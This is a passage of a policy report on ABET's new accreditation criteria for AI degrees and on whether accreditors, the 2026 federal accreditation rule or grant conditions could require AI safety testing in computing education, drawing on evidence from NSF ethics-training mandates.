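The Delegation was due to take its final vote on November 6, 2026, and CSAB (2026) expected it to approve the criteria. Neither ABET nor CSAB appears to have published the result by the start of December. Approval seems likely, because CSAB was similarly confident in 2024 about new criteria for information systems degrees, and those are now in force.

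If the Delegation did approve the AI criteria, the CAC will first apply them to reviews in fall 2027. A university that wants one of those reviews must apply by January 31, 2027, and will get a decision in summer 2028. The degree must have had at least one graduate in the two academic years before the visit, which rules out the newest AI majors. Until the criteria take effect, an AI degree can seek accreditation under the general criteria alone.

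### What happens in a review

A department submits a self-study report by July 1 describing how it meets each criterion. Between September and December, a team visits the campus, typically for three days. The team usually has a chair, normally a member of the CAC, and one evaluator for each degree under review. The evaluators are volunteers from universities, industry and government. They normally come from a list kept by the lead society, CSAB, so CSAB helps choose the people who will interpret the criteria it drafted.

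The team interviews professors and students, reads transcripts and graded work, and looks for evidence that the program covers each required topic. It looks more closely at student outcomes, the abilities that graduates are supposed to have. The program must have a documented process for assessing how far students attain each outcome, and must use the results to improve its teaching. A department that finds its students are weak on an outcome has to respond, but the criteria set no pass mark.

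The team then grades any shortcomings it finds. This table lists ABET's grades, with invented examples of how an evaluator might apply each one to the topic of responsible AI.

| Finding | What it means | Possible example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The program does not satisfy the criterion | No required course covers the topic | An accredited program usually gets two years to fix it; ABET can turn down a new program |
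| Weakness | Compliance is too weak to protect the program's quality | One guest lecture, with no graded work | The program must fix it and report back, or have another visit, in about two years |
| Concern | The program complies now but might not later | The only professor who teaches the topic is about to retire | No early review for this alone |
| Observation | A suggestion that does not affect accreditation | The evaluator recommends adding a lab | Nothing |

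A program without Deficiencies or Weaknesses normally has its next review after six years. An accredited program with a Deficiency has to "show cause" why it should stay accredited, and must tell its students and professors the reasons within 60 days. The CAC cannot give it a second show-cause period for the same Deficiency. If the program still falls short, it loses accreditation and has to inform students and stop claiming accreditation in its publications, but the university can keep offering the degree.

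Most departments can avoid that outcome. The university can correct errors of fact within seven days of the visit. It then receives a draft statement and has 30 days to respond, and the CAC does not vote until the following July. ABET counts a shortcoming as resolved if the department makes the change during the same academic year and documents it. So a department that hears in October that it has neglected responsible AI can add the material in the spring and avoid the finding, in which case the accreditation decision will not show that the criterion changed the course.

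The public learns only whether a degree is accredited. ABET treats its correspondence with programs as confidential, and a university may not advertise how long its accreditation lasts. Nobody outside ABET can tell how many departments added lectures after a visit or what evaluators thought of those lectures. A researcher would have to collect old and new syllabi from departments to find out whether an AI safety criterion had changed courses.

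### What "topics, not courses" allows

The general criteria and every set of program criteria in computing include the statement that the requirements "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses." ABET can therefore require a program to cover responsible AI, but not to offer a separate course on it. A department can give the topic a full semester, spread it across five courses or fit it into one week. An evaluator who thinks a separate course would be better can say so only as an Observation.

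This rule gives departments flexibility that many need. A small college may have nobody who can teach a full course on AI safety but several professors who could each cover part of it. Students may also remember security or ethics better when they meet it inside a programming assignment. But this flexibility also means that a reader cannot tell from the criteria how much any student will learn.

The rule allows minimum hours. The criteria for information systems degrees require at least 15 credit hours on the setting in which the systems operate, such as business or health care, without naming a course. ABET could in principle require three credit hours of AI safety in the same way. Most departments would meet that requirement with a single course, though, and many would object that ABET was effectively prescribing one. The AI criteria set totals for computing and mathematics but no minimum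 for any of the seven topics.

### The least a department could do

Suppose a university has an accredited computer science degree and now wants accreditation for its AI major. Its courses cover programming, machine learning and the other technical topics, but the university has not yet addressed "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI."

The department could set aside one week of its required machine learning course. The professor would lecture on biased training data and privacy law on Tuesday, and on Thursday would cover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Students would take a ten-question quiz. In the self-study, the department would list the machine learning course beside the topic and attach the syllabus and some graded quizzes.

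The department uses the final project, in which each team trains a classifier and reports its accuracy, to show that graduates can "evaluate" AI solutions. It scores the reports, finds that most teams did well but a few used the wrong metric, and promises an extra tutorial.

If each lecture lasts 75 minutes, the week takes up two and a half hours. Fourteen courses of 40 hours come to 560 hours, so the topic takes up less than half of one percent of the required AI and computing teaching. The added time could be even less, because ABET lets a program satisfy overlapping requirements once. The general criteria already require coverage of security, privacy and the social impact of computing. If the department's ethics and security courses already use AI examples, it can count those courses toward the AI criteria without changing them.

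An evaluator who works on AI security could reasonably find two lectures too thin and record a Weakness, while one who teaches databases might accept them as covering the topic. The standard's text offers little guidance to either. A student could also complete this program without ever trying to make an AI system do something harmful, deciding what an agent may do without permission, or writing up an incident.

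### Wording that would compel safety testing

A version of the criteria that left less room might contain these three requirements:

> Graduates will be able to test an AI system for dangerous behavior before release, estimate how often it fails, and explain what the tests could have missed. Fundamental topics must include AI safety: testing for dangerous behavior, robustness to unfamiliar and hostile inputs, oversight of autonomous agents, and incident reporting. Each student must complete a project that includes a safety test of a working AI system and a written report of the results.

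The student outcome would have the most effect, because the department would have to find out whether its students could run a safety test, which a quiz on privacy law cannot show. Listing the four parts of the topic would let an evaluator check each one, so a department that taught only robustness would have a Deficiency. The project would produce graded work that the team could read during the visit. None of the three prescribes a course.

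ABET has accepted comparable detail before. Its criteria for cybersecurity degrees list eight areas and define each in a phrase, and they require students to apply "adversarial thinking." The data science criteria require data ethics "including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness." A similar phrase would work here and could be much shorter than the version above. If the ethics topic read "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI, including testing for dangerous behavior," a program could no longer meet it with lectures on bias alone. This wording is probably the most CSAB's committees would accept in the near future.

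There are good arguments against going further. Testing methods change quickly, and a detailed list could be out of date before ABET finished revising it. Departments already have trouble hiring people who can teach AI, and few of CSAB's volunteer evaluators are likely to have tested an AI agent for dangerous behavior. Strict wording with inexperienced evaluators could create a lot of paperwork without teaching students much. A careless evaluator could decide that a student had met all three requirements by typing ten rude prompts into a chatbot and reporting that it refused them all.

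If the Delegation approved the AI criteria in November, anyone who wants to add safety to them will have to start a new revision. On ABET's usual schedule, a draft that the CAC approved in July 2027 would go out for comment that fall, return for a final vote in fall 2028 and first affect reviews in fall 2029.

### The attempt to require AI in computer science degrees

Even strong AI criteria would miss most students who learn to build AI systems, because the criteria apply to degrees by title. AI concentrations outnumber AI majors, and a concentration within a computer science degree normally falls under the computer science criteria, which do not mention AI, unless the university asks ABET to review it as a separate program.

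In July 2024 the CAC approved a proposal, printed in ABET's *2025-2026 Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs*, that would have added AI and software engineering to the subjects that need "substantial coverage." Students would also have needed "exposure to" specialized platforms, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing. Most of the additions match the names of knowledge areas in CS2023, so CSAB was probably trying to align its criteria with the new curriculum guidelines.

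CSAB's board read the public feedback received by February 1, 2025, and decided that day not to go ahead with the proposal (CSAB, 2025). ABET kept accepting comments until June. On October 24, 2025, the Delegation let CSAB withdraw the proposal (CSAB, 2025). At the same meeting, the Delegation released the criteria for AI degrees.

CSAB did not say which objections persuaded it. The proposal combined AI with five other subjects but kept the computer science minimum at 40 credit hours, so departments at that minimum would have had to take time from other topics. Departments may have objected to the amount of new material rather than to AI. But an AI requirement would also have been a real change for the many departments whose general computing degree has no required AI course.

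The CAC's latest proposal for computer science goes in the opposite direction. It would replace "substantial coverage" and "exposure to" with looser phrases, such as "additional fundamental topics in computer science that provide breadth." The proposal does not mention AI, so a department could count either AI or another topic, such as graphics, toward breadth.

### "Responsible use" of AI in every computing degree

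The general criteria would reach far more students than the AI criteria, and the CAC has proposed adding AI to them. The curriculum criterion now requires "techniques, skills, and tools necessary for computing practice." The proposal, which the CAC approved in July 2026, would insert "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" after "tools." An accompanying proposed definition of the professional responsibilities that graduates must recognize refers to codes of ethics.

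"Use" could mean only using AI tools, or it could also cover building AI into products. On the narrow reading, students would learn when they may use a coding assistant, how to check its output, and why they should not paste a client's data into it. On the broad reading, they would also learn to test the AI systems they build for other people.

The phrase's position favors the narrow reading. It would sit in the item on tools that computing professionals need for their work. The next two items cover security and privacy, and the impact of computing on people and society. A drafter concerned with the safety of AI products would more likely have changed one of those, but the proposal changes neither.

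ABET's statement on AI and accreditation indirectly supports the same reading. In it, ABET commits itself to "the responsible use of AI technologies," meaning adoption with clear ethical principles, human judgment and protection of academic integrity. The statement is about how ABET and universities use AI, and expressly not about course content, but it shows what the phrase means to the people who will approve the criterion.

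An evaluator could still accept either reading, since a company that puts a chatbot on its website is also using AI. The two readings overlap more than they did a few years ago because programmers now let AI agents edit files and run commands. A student who learns to use such an agent responsibly has to decide which permissions to give it and when to stop it, which is one of the four AI safety topics. But the student would practice this only as a user and would not have to test whether an agent behaves dangerously.

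Final action on the proposal is due in fall 2027, according to CSAB (2026). On ABET's usual schedule, the CAC would first apply the new wording in fall 2028. Programs have a full review only every six years, so one visited in fall 2027 might not have to show an evaluator its teaching on AI until fall 2033.

The Delegation was also due to decide on November 6 whether to release this proposal for comment, and its decision does not seem to be public either. ABET accepted comments until mid-June in each of the last two rounds. If it does so again, anyone who wants safety testing in every accredited computing degree has until about June 2027 to ask for it. The CAC could widen the phrase to "the responsible use and safety testing of artificial intelligence" and send it to the final vote without another year of comment.

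## How far government can push accreditors, and how many programs they reach

Federal officials would have little leverage to make ABET require safety testing. The government's main power over accreditors is deciding whose approval counts for student aid, and ABET's does not. Pressure can still influence ABET in other ways, as it did in 2025 when ABET removed references to diversity from its criteria. But even if ABET agreed to require safety testing, the requirement would miss many computing students, because most colleges do not ask ABET to review their computing degrees.

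### From federal recognition to student aid

Students receive more than $100 billion a year in federal grants and loans. For its students to be eligible, a college needs a state license, an agreement with the Department of Education, and accreditation from a body that the Secretary of Education recognizes. An accreditor applies for recognition by submitting its standards and procedures to the department's staff. An advisory committee reviews the application, and a senior official decides.

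If the Secretary of Education withdrew recognition from an institutional accreditor, the colleges it accredits would have to find another one or lose their students' federal aid. Accreditors therefore have a strong reason to satisfy the department, and colleges have a strong reason to satisfy their accreditors.

Institutional accreditors could reach nearly every computing student, but they seldom decide what a major contains. The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges, for example, requires at least 30 credit hours of general education in a bachelor's degree, spread over the humanities, the social sciences, and science or mathematics, but it has no list of topics for computer science. If it added AI safety to general education, English majors would have to study the subject too, and the course would probably be too basic for students who will build AI agents.

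A programmatic accreditor controls access to student aid mainly when a school teaches only one subject, such as midwifery. Computing departments nearly always belong to larger colleges, whose students already have access to aid through the college's institutional accreditor.

### ABET has no recognition to lose

The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), a private association of colleges, runs its own recognition system, which has no effect on student aid. CHEA's *Recognized Accrediting Organizations* (2016) lists ABET as recognized by CHEA but no longer by the department. ABET then withdrew from CHEA's system too, according to CHEA's *Recognition Decision Summary* (2019). A later CHEA chart (2021) lists ABET among the accreditors that neither body recognizes any longer, and ABET is missing from CHEA's 2025 list of recognized accreditors (CHEA, 2025). Some university websites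 still call ABET "CHEA-recognized," which is out of date.

ABET has lost little by going without recognition from the US Department of Education. Employers and state licensing boards know its name, and computing students don't need its approval to get federal loans. But the department has no recognition to take away from ABET, and its conditions for recognition do not apply to ABET.

### What the 2026 accreditation rule changes

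In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14279, *Reforming Accreditation to Strengthen Higher Education*. It directed the Secretary of Education to recognize new accreditors and to make accreditors require that colleges prioritize "intellectual diversity" among their faculty. The Department of Education published a draft rule in August 2026 and the final rule on October 30. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reported that the final version made "no substantive changes" and takes effect on July 1, 2027. The draft, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (Department of Education, 2026), explains the provisions in detail. Four of them matter most here.

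Accreditors must check that a college protects academic freedom for all faculty, whatever their viewpoint. They must also have a policy that promotes intellectual diversity and includes a way to measure how students and professors perceive the range of views at the college. Colleges with a religious mission get exceptions.

A recognized accreditor may not share staff, equipment or computer systems with an association that promotes the profession students in its accredited programs are training for. It must set its own dues and budget, and it may not ask the association for feedback on its accreditation standards. From July 2028, the two may not have offices in the same building.

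**The new rule lets new accreditors seek recognition sooner.** Until now an accreditor needed two years of experience before it could apply. It can now apply once it is legally established, has standards and procedures, and has received one application for accreditation. It must accredit at least one college or program before the Secretary can recognize it.

To renew its recognition, an accreditor must show that a college or program relies on its approval to take part in a federal program. A newly recognized accreditor has two years to meet this requirement, or its recognition ends.

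ABET is unlikely to return to the system because it would need a federal link, although an agency could create one for it. Under the rule, a condition in a grant or funding announcement counts as evidence of a link. If the NSF limited a scholarship program to students in ABET-accredited degrees, ABET could apply for recognition on that basis.

ABET would then have to change how it works. The ACM, which promotes the computing profession, helps write the computing criteria through its membership in CSAB. The statute exempts some accreditors that do not control student aid from its general test of independence, and ABET might qualify. But the ban on seeking an association's feedback about standards seems to cover every recognized accreditor. The ACM can help put AI safety into ABET's criteria partly because ABET is outside the federal system.

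Two other associations, the American Veterinary Medical Association and the Association of Theological Schools, already plan to separate from their accrediting bodies, according to *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation* (Blake, 2026). Republican policymakers have argued for years that close ties between accreditors and trade groups lead to unnecessary standards and higher costs. An association of working professionals does stand to gain from making its profession harder to enter.

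The rule's answer to that problem could also make it harder for a recognized accreditor to add AI safety to its standards. The accreditor may not restrict access to a profession unless it notifies the Secretary of "clear and convincing evidence" that the restriction is necessary. It must also show that the restriction's public benefits outweigh its costs and that no less restrictive measure would work. Raising the cost or level of required education counts as a restriction if it may benefit a related association. Replacing an existing unit with a safety unit would probably be acceptable, but an extra safety course that lengthened the degree could be challenged, and evidence that such a course makes software safer would be hard to find.

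### New accreditors and competition over standards

Jade Foster of the National Council for AI Workforce Program Accreditation was an alternate on the committee that negotiated the rule, representing unrecognized accreditors. Such a body could now seek recognition much sooner, provided some federal program would rely on its approval. It could also write standards for AI programs without going through ABET's committees.

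The committee's main representative for new accreditors was Mark Becker of the Commission for Public Higher Education, which public university systems in six southern states founded in 2025. States can influence the standards of an accreditor that their own universities set up. Those systems could propose that the commission require every computing graduate to learn how to supervise an AI agent, although each system could also tell its own campuses to teach it.

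Whether competition among accreditors would help depends on what colleges want from them. The department expects accreditors to compete by giving more useful information, such as graded ratings instead of a pass or fail. It cites a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri in which a monopoly certifier reveals little and competing certifiers reveal more. A rating of how well a program teaches safety testing would be useful to employers who care about that skill.

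But colleges pay for accreditation, and under the new rule they can switch accreditors more easily. A computing department that finds a safety requirement expensive could look for an accreditor without one. The Education Department says it does not expect a "race to the bottom," because every recognized accreditor must still meet the federal criteria. Those criteria don't cover AI safety, so accreditors could still compete by leaving it out. The Education Department concedes that evidence on the effects of switching is limited because few colleges have done it.

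### Does the rule control what colleges teach?

The department argues that the rule respects the ban on regulating accreditors' standards because it governs how accreditors work and leaves the content of the standards to them, except where the statute requires otherwise. It says it does not intend to prescribe particular college policies. It also dropped a proposed definition of academic freedom after some negotiators objected, and now offers the text only as an option. Accreditors remain free to add any lawful standard consistent with quality.

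Supporters say that accreditors had been imposing content of their own. Nicholas Kent, the department's top higher education official, said they had acted as a "cartel" to protect their own interests, and Representative Tim Walberg, who chairs the House education committee, accused them of "pushing ideological agendas" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). The negotiators also reached consensus on the text, with all of them supporting it except the representatives of students and veterans, who abstained (American Council on Education, 2026). The consensus helps the department's case, though the department had chosen the negotiators.

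Critics see the rule as a new way for the president to influence colleges. Mike Gavin of the Alliance for Higher Education, a nonprofit that opposes government overreach, predicted that the administration would "weaponize" it. Ha (2026) warned in *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED's Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark* that the proposal would erode academic freedom and expand political influence over colleges. The department received more than 7,000 comments and finished responding to them in just over a month.

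The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, writes in *The good, the bad, and the vague in the new college accreditation rule* (2026) that the rule strengthens campus speech protections in some places and risks causing problems in others. FIRE also notes that earlier federal rules contained little about free speech or academic freedom and left accreditors substantial freedom to set their own standards.

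The critics have the better argument on intellectual diversity. By requiring accreditors to adopt a policy promoting intellectual diversity, with required elements, the department sets part of the content of their standards, even if it calls the rule procedural. A court might still uphold the provision, since Congress lets the Secretary set criteria for deciding whether an accreditor is reliable.

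None of this lets the Secretary order a course on AI safety. But a later Secretary could copy the method and require accreditors to check that each college "maintains a policy" on teaching students to use AI safely. Colleges would then write policies, which is much easier than changing courses. Opponents would also have a strong case that the requirement breaks the ban on regulating standards.

### Accreditors that gave up recognition

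Some programmatic accreditors have decided that recognition is not worth the effort. In 2026 the councils that accredit programs in midwifery, public health and chiropractic withdrew their applications to keep it, according to AACRAO, an association of college registrars and admissions officers. Kent presented the withdrawals as proof that the administration was holding accreditors to standards they could not or would not meet. The public health council's executive director said its decision followed two years of analysis and that the recognition process had become more political under successive administrations.

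The withdrawals had very little effect on students. Of the accreditors that withdrew, only the midwifery council controlled access to student aid, and it did so for just two of its 11 member schools. Those schools had 18 months to find another accreditor, which protected their students' aid. The council's reasons for withdrawing included the cost of recognition and a preference for CHEA's system.

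Federal recognition matters more in professions where state licensing rules require a degree from a program with a federally recognized accreditor. If an accreditor in one of those fields gave up recognition, graduates of the programs it accredits might not be able to work in the profession. Computing has no comparable licensing rules, so the department would gain little influence over computing degrees even if ABET became federally recognized again.

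### Why ABET dropped diversity from its criteria

ABET changed its standards under federal pressure in 2025, although it had no federal recognition at stake. Its 2024–2025 criteria required civil engineering students to learn to apply principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, along with sustainability, risk and resilience, to engineering problems. The 2025–2026 criteria kept sustainability, risk and resilience but dropped diversity, equity and inclusion. The computing criteria had less to remove, because their student outcome on teamwork, which requires graduates to function effectively as a member or leader of a team, had never mentioned inclusion.

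ABET removed the references early in 2025, after President Trump had signed executive orders against DEI programs. A January order told agencies to make federal grant recipients certify that they run no DEI programs that break antidiscrimination law. A false certification could expose a university to heavy financial penalties, so universities would not want an accreditor to require something that an official might later call illegal. Several states had also restricted DEI work at public universities. Executive Order 14279 does not explain the change, because it came later, in April, and concerned recognized accreditors.

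This suggests that the government can influence ABET through the universities that pay for its reviews. The pressure also worked quickly compared with a normal revision, which takes about two years. But ABET only had to delete text, which didn't require any department to hire a professor, find room in a degree or show an evaluator student work. A demand to add AI safety would require all three, so universities would have reason to resist it.

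### The push for nutrition in medical schools

The closest recent case of federal officials asking for more teaching on a subject comes from medicine. On August 27, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Education Secretary Linda McMahon called on the main medical education organizations to strengthen nutrition training. They wanted changes to premedical courses, the medical school curriculum, licensing exams, residencies, specialist certification and continuing education. They asked for written plans, with timelines and measurable milestones, by September 10.

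Two weeks is too short to redesign a curriculum, so the deadline was mainly a test of whether the organizations would cooperate. Kennedy had already threatened that spring to cut his department's funding to medical schools without nutrition courses. McMahon had less room to make threats, because section 3403(b) bars her from directing a college's curriculum or controlling an accreditor.

The Association of American Medical Colleges replied that medical schools already taught nutrition, citing a survey in which all of the schools said they covered it. The two sides were measuring different things, since a school can truthfully report that it covers nutrition after a few lectures on vitamins in a biochemistry course, even if its graduates have never practiced advising a patient with diabetes about food. A survey asking computing departments whether they cover responsible AI would have the same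 problem.

In early 2026 the health department announced that more than 50 medical schools, roughly a quarter of the country's total, had agreed to provide about 40 hours of nutrition education, or an equivalent, starting that fall. Texas went further in 2025 and passed a law requiring its medical schools to teach nutrition.

Officials obtained a written, numerical commitment within several months, without a new federal regulation or an act of Congress. That is the first of the four steps between a requirement and changed practice, and possibly the start of the second. The new teaching began only this fall, so it is too early to say how much of the 40 hours is new material rather than relabeled biochemistry. Evidence that doctors treat patients differently would take years longer.

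The approach would be harder to use in computing. The United States has about 200 medical schools, and officials could put pressure on them through their heavy dependence on federal health money and through the rule that doctors must pass exams and graduate from an approved school to practice. By contrast, well over 1,000 colleges award computing degrees, many of them have little or no federal research money, and programmers don't need a license. A voluntary pledge might still attract the larger departments, especially if a funder paid for the teaching materials. It would also be legally safer than threatening to cut unrelated grants, which would raise the First Amendment problems that Harvard's case illustrates.

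### How many computing students ABET reaches

No official source seems to report what share of computing graduates come from accredited degrees, so the figures here are rough estimates. About 300 to 400 of the well over 1,000 US colleges that award computing bachelor's degrees, or roughly a quarter to a third, have at least one computing degree that ABET accredits.

The share of graduates is probably higher, because accredited degrees are more common at large public universities than at small private colleges. US colleges award about 110,000 computing bachelor's degrees a year. The 569 institutions that Muzny and colleagues surveyed produce 86% of computer science graduates, or about 165 each. If 350 accredited colleges each produced that many, they would account for around 58,000 graduates, about half the total. If they instead matched the average for all colleges, which is at most 110,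 they would produce no more than about 38,000, or a third.

The true share is likely toward the lower end, because this calculation includes graduates of unaccredited programs at universities that also have an accredited one. A university may, for example, have an accredited degree in computer science but unaccredited ones in information technology and data science. ABET requires accredited programs to publish their enrollment and graduation numbers, so a better figure could be compiled from those.

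| Group | Approximate size | Reach of ABET's computing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges that award computing bachelor's degrees | Well over 1,000 | 300 to 400 have an accredited degree |
| Computing bachelor's graduates | 110,000 a year | A third to a half |
| Computing master's graduates | More than 50,000 a year | Few or none |
| AI majors | 73 in April 2026 | None under the AI criteria before fall 2027 |

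Master's programs are a large gap in ABET's coverage of computing. In 2019, CHEA listed ABET's scope in computing as bachelor's degrees only, though ABET has since added two-year cybersecurity degrees. Many people who train or deploy AI models have a master's degree or a doctorate, and some of them studied physics or mathematics as undergraduates. Those who did could finish their education without taking a computing course that ABET had reviewed.

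Several leading departments, including those at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, have also chosen to go without ABET accreditation for their computer science degrees. Their graduates are especially likely to work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so a count of students in accredited programs probably overstates ABET's influence on AI development. Some strong departments do take part, including Georgia Tech's.

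The students ABET does reach matter too. Most organizations that use AI will buy a model and connect it to their own data and software, and graduates of ordinary state universities will do much of that work. A hospital's IT department is more likely to hire from a nearby public university than from Stanford, and someone in that department has to decide whether an AI agent may change patient records.

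### Why engineering is different

Nearly all US engineering degrees are accredited, mainly because of licensing. Offering engineering services to the public generally requires a state license as a professional engineer. The standard route to a license is an accredited degree, two exams and about four years of experience. In many states, graduates of unaccredited programs must work longer before qualifying, and some states may not accept their degrees at all.

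Most engineers never get a license, because companies can usually employ unlicensed engineers to work on their own products. But 18-year-olds choosing an engineering school do not know whether they will need one. A school that gave up accreditation would close off a career for some of its students, and competing schools would point that out. The requirement therefore shapes nearly every program, even though it directly affects only a minority of graduates.

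Federal hiring adds to the pressure. The government's standard for engineering jobs accepts a degree from an engineering school with at least one ABET-accredited program, and requires other applicants to show particular coursework or other proof. The standard for computer scientists requires 30 credit hours in computing, mathematics and statistics, and does not mention ABET.

Computing once had a small incentive of the same kind. People who want to represent inventors before the US Patent and Trademark Office must show technical training, and for many years a computer science degree met the requirement automatically only if ABET or its predecessor had accredited it. In 2023 the office decided to accept any bachelor of science in computer science from an accredited college. The old rule was hard to defend because it denied automatic qualification to graduates of some of the country's best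 departments.

Without such incentives, a computing department weighs the burden of accreditation against modest benefits. It has to prepare for a review, pay fees and keep its degree within ABET's requirements, including those for mathematics and science, which limit students' choice of courses. Accreditation may help a little-known college reassure parents and employers, but a famous department gains almost nothing from it because recruiters will come anyway.

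Government could give departments a reason to seek accreditation without changing the curriculum. A federal agency or a state could prefer graduates of accredited programs when it hires people to run AI systems, or ask contractors to do so. Any safety requirement in ABET's criteria would then affect more departments. But the preference would also shut out capable people who learned the work elsewhere, as the patent office's old rule did. And until ABET's criteria require safety testing, it would reward a credential that gives employers very little evidence of whether a graduate can do that testing.

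## What happened when grants required training or teaching

Many departments without ABET accreditation receive research grants, so a condition on that money could reach students whom accreditation misses. Congress and federal agencies have used grants to require training or teaching before. Most universities and schools met the literal requirements, but there is little evidence that this changed the behavior of the people they taught. Funders have had more effect when they required a step in the work itself, such as a safety review before an experiment begins.

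### From an act of Congress to an online module

The America COMPETES Act, a 2007 science funding law, required the NSF to make every institution applying for research or education money include in its proposal a plan to train the project's students and postdoctoral researchers in the responsible conduct of research (RCR). RCR training includes the honest handling of data, authorship, plagiarism and conflicts of interest.

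The NSF's own rule, which took effect in January 2010, required less. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Review of Institutions’ Implementation of NSF’s Responsible Conduct of Research Requirements* (2017), a university official only had to certify that a plan existed, and the proposal did not have to include it. The rule covered only students and postdocs paid from an NSF research grant, so a community college with only education grants had no duty under it. The House members who drafted the law had expected the NSF to publish guidelines or templates promptly, but it had published none by July 2017.

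*America COMPETES at 5 years* (Phillips, Nestor and colleagues, 2017) reports that the NSF set no minimum hours, topics or format because it thought the research community was best placed to choose them. In 2008 the NSF paid for a workshop at the National Academy of Engineering, where experts concluded that online courses without an instructor are inadequate and that ethics "is not a vaccine that can be administered in one dose." The NSF publicized this advice but did not require anyone to follow it.

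Phillips and colleagues then looked up the plans that 108 of the most research-intensive universities had posted online in 2015, and found 91 that were clear enough to analyze.

| What the experts advised in 2008 | What the 91 plans required in 2015 |
|---|---|
| More than online modules | 75 plans (82%) let at least some trainees finish online or by taking a handout |
| More than one session | 78 plans (86%) required training only once |
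| Content that fits the trainee's career stage | 28 plans (31%) varied the training by career stage |
| Content that fits the discipline | No plan did this |
| Professors who take part | No plan required it |

Nearly three quarters of the plans required less than eight hours of training. At five universities, including Berkeley, an undergraduate could satisfy the rule by receiving a handout. Michigan State had instead written 16 plans for different disciplines, and it was not counted among the 91 because it had no single plan.

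Most universities relied on the same online course, from the Collaborative Institutional Training Initiative (CITI). Phillips and colleagues suggest that many already subscribed to CITI for its training on human subjects, so its modules on responsible conduct of research cost them nothing extra. They also suspect that the administrators who wrote the plans knew more about compliance than about teaching. Some universities ran much better courses than they required. Emory, for example, had an impressive range of activities on research ethics, but its NSF plan consisted of the CITI course.

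The NIH has a stricter rule for people on its training awards, who must receive at least eight hours of face-to-face instruction, repeated at each career stage and at least every four years. It rejects plans that are only online, and reviewers rate each plan as acceptable or unacceptable when they read the proposal. Of the 91 universities, 89 also held an NIH training award, so nearly all of them had to teach some trainees in person. Yet about four fifths let at least some NSF-funded trainees finish with an online module or a handout. This comparison is the best evidence that the wording of a training condition matters, because it looks at the same universities under different rules.

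In 2013 the inspector general's staff directly contacted 53 institutions of different sizes, then set aside five community colleges that had only education grants. Of the other 48, 11 had no plan for training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) three years after the rule took effect. Eight of the 11 wrote one after hearing from the inspectors.

Some of the plans that did exist required very little. At least one institution asked trainees only to read a federal introduction to the subject, and at least one counted ordinary training in lab safety or data security as meeting the requirement. The inspectors thought such approaches did little to educate anyone, but they had no basis for finding a violation because the NSF had never defined "appropriate training." Trainees described the online modules as common sense, repetitive or irrelevant to their research. One undergraduate did not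 know why she was taking the course, because she had applied for a part-time campus job without realizing that the NSF paid for the project.

At 22 of the 44 institutions with data on timing, people could also start research before their training. One graduate student worked on a grant for nearly two semesters before being trained, and in that time put plagiarized text into a report to the NSF.

The rule also didn't cover the people the NSF most often found to have plagiarized. In fiscal years 2012 to 2016, 67 of the agency's 70 plagiarism findings were against faculty members or project leaders. Faculty write most NSF proposals, which probably explains part of the imbalance. But several faculty members told investigators they hadn't known that copied text needs quotation marks.

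The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, had suggested a lighter review in which inspectors would need only a copy of the plan and proof of attendance. The NSF Office of Inspector General replied that such a check would add little value. The council's reading of the rule was fair, though, since the NSF had asked for little more than that. Universities can enforce attendance strictly. Virginia Tech's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Responsible Conduct of Research* gives trainees 30 days to finish and warns that the university may freeze the project's account if they don't.

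An NSF rule that required "appropriate training in AI safety" would probably have the same result. CITI or a competitor would write a module, universities would add it to their existing list, and NSF could report that nearly everyone had completed it.

### What ethics training changed

Several research teams have tested whether courses in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) do any good. They usually report an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* (Mumford, 2017) reviewed this work for the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

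The first large analysis, by Alison Antes and colleagues in 2009, combined 26 studies of 3,041 people, most of them doctoral students. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after training would outscore about 66% of people without it, compared with 50% if the training did nothing. Mumford calls this a weak but beneficial effect.

Most of the 26 studies measured moral reasoning with general tests, such as the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to weigh the considerations in a written dilemma. These tests did not measure conduct in the laboratory. Courses had larger effects, of 0.5 to 0.7, if they lasted more than nine hours, used real cases, gave students several kinds of practice and had them talk with the instructor. Separate seminars also did better than ethics material inside existing courses. That is a problem for ABET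 accreditation, because its criteria let a department spread a topic across its courses.

Many of those 26 courses were special projects with outside funding, so Antes and colleagues then studied ordinary ones. They tested 173 doctoral students in 21 RCR courses at major research universities, before and after the course. The test described situations in the student's own field and asked for the best responses. The effect was −0.08, effectively zero. The answers suggested that some students had become more self-protective, as if taking a course showed that they were ethical.

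A later analysis, which Logan Watts led and Mumford co-wrote, had more positive results. Across 66 studies, 106 courses and 10,069 participants, it found sizable benefits that had grown considerably over the previous decade. It is hard to know how far this applies to a compulsory online module, because teachers who publish evaluations of their courses are probably more interested in teaching ethics than the average compliance office is. The 2010 result shows how large that difference can be. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a review of 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020, recommends analyzing different learning outcomes separately, because a method that teaches facts well may not improve decisions.

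The most encouraging results come from Mumford's own university, Oklahoma, where about 600 graduate students a year take a two-day course built on cases and role play. The average effect on decisions was 0.91, and it held up over five years as instructors changed. Six months after the course, trained students considered other people's perspectives and planned for contingencies more than untrained students did. After the course began, the graduate dean heard about serious misconduct sooner, and from students who had taken it. These reports are weaker evidence for the course than they seem, because every student on a stipend takes it. The same group designed the course, the test and the evaluation.

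Of the four steps from a written rule to changed practice, the NSF requirement clearly completed the first, and completed the second only in that modules now exist. Its effect on what trainees can do ranges from none to moderate, depending on the course. Nobody seems to know whether it reduced misconduct. Mumford explains that researchers seldom measure actual ethical breaches because they are uncommon and because watching for them raises ethical problems of its own.

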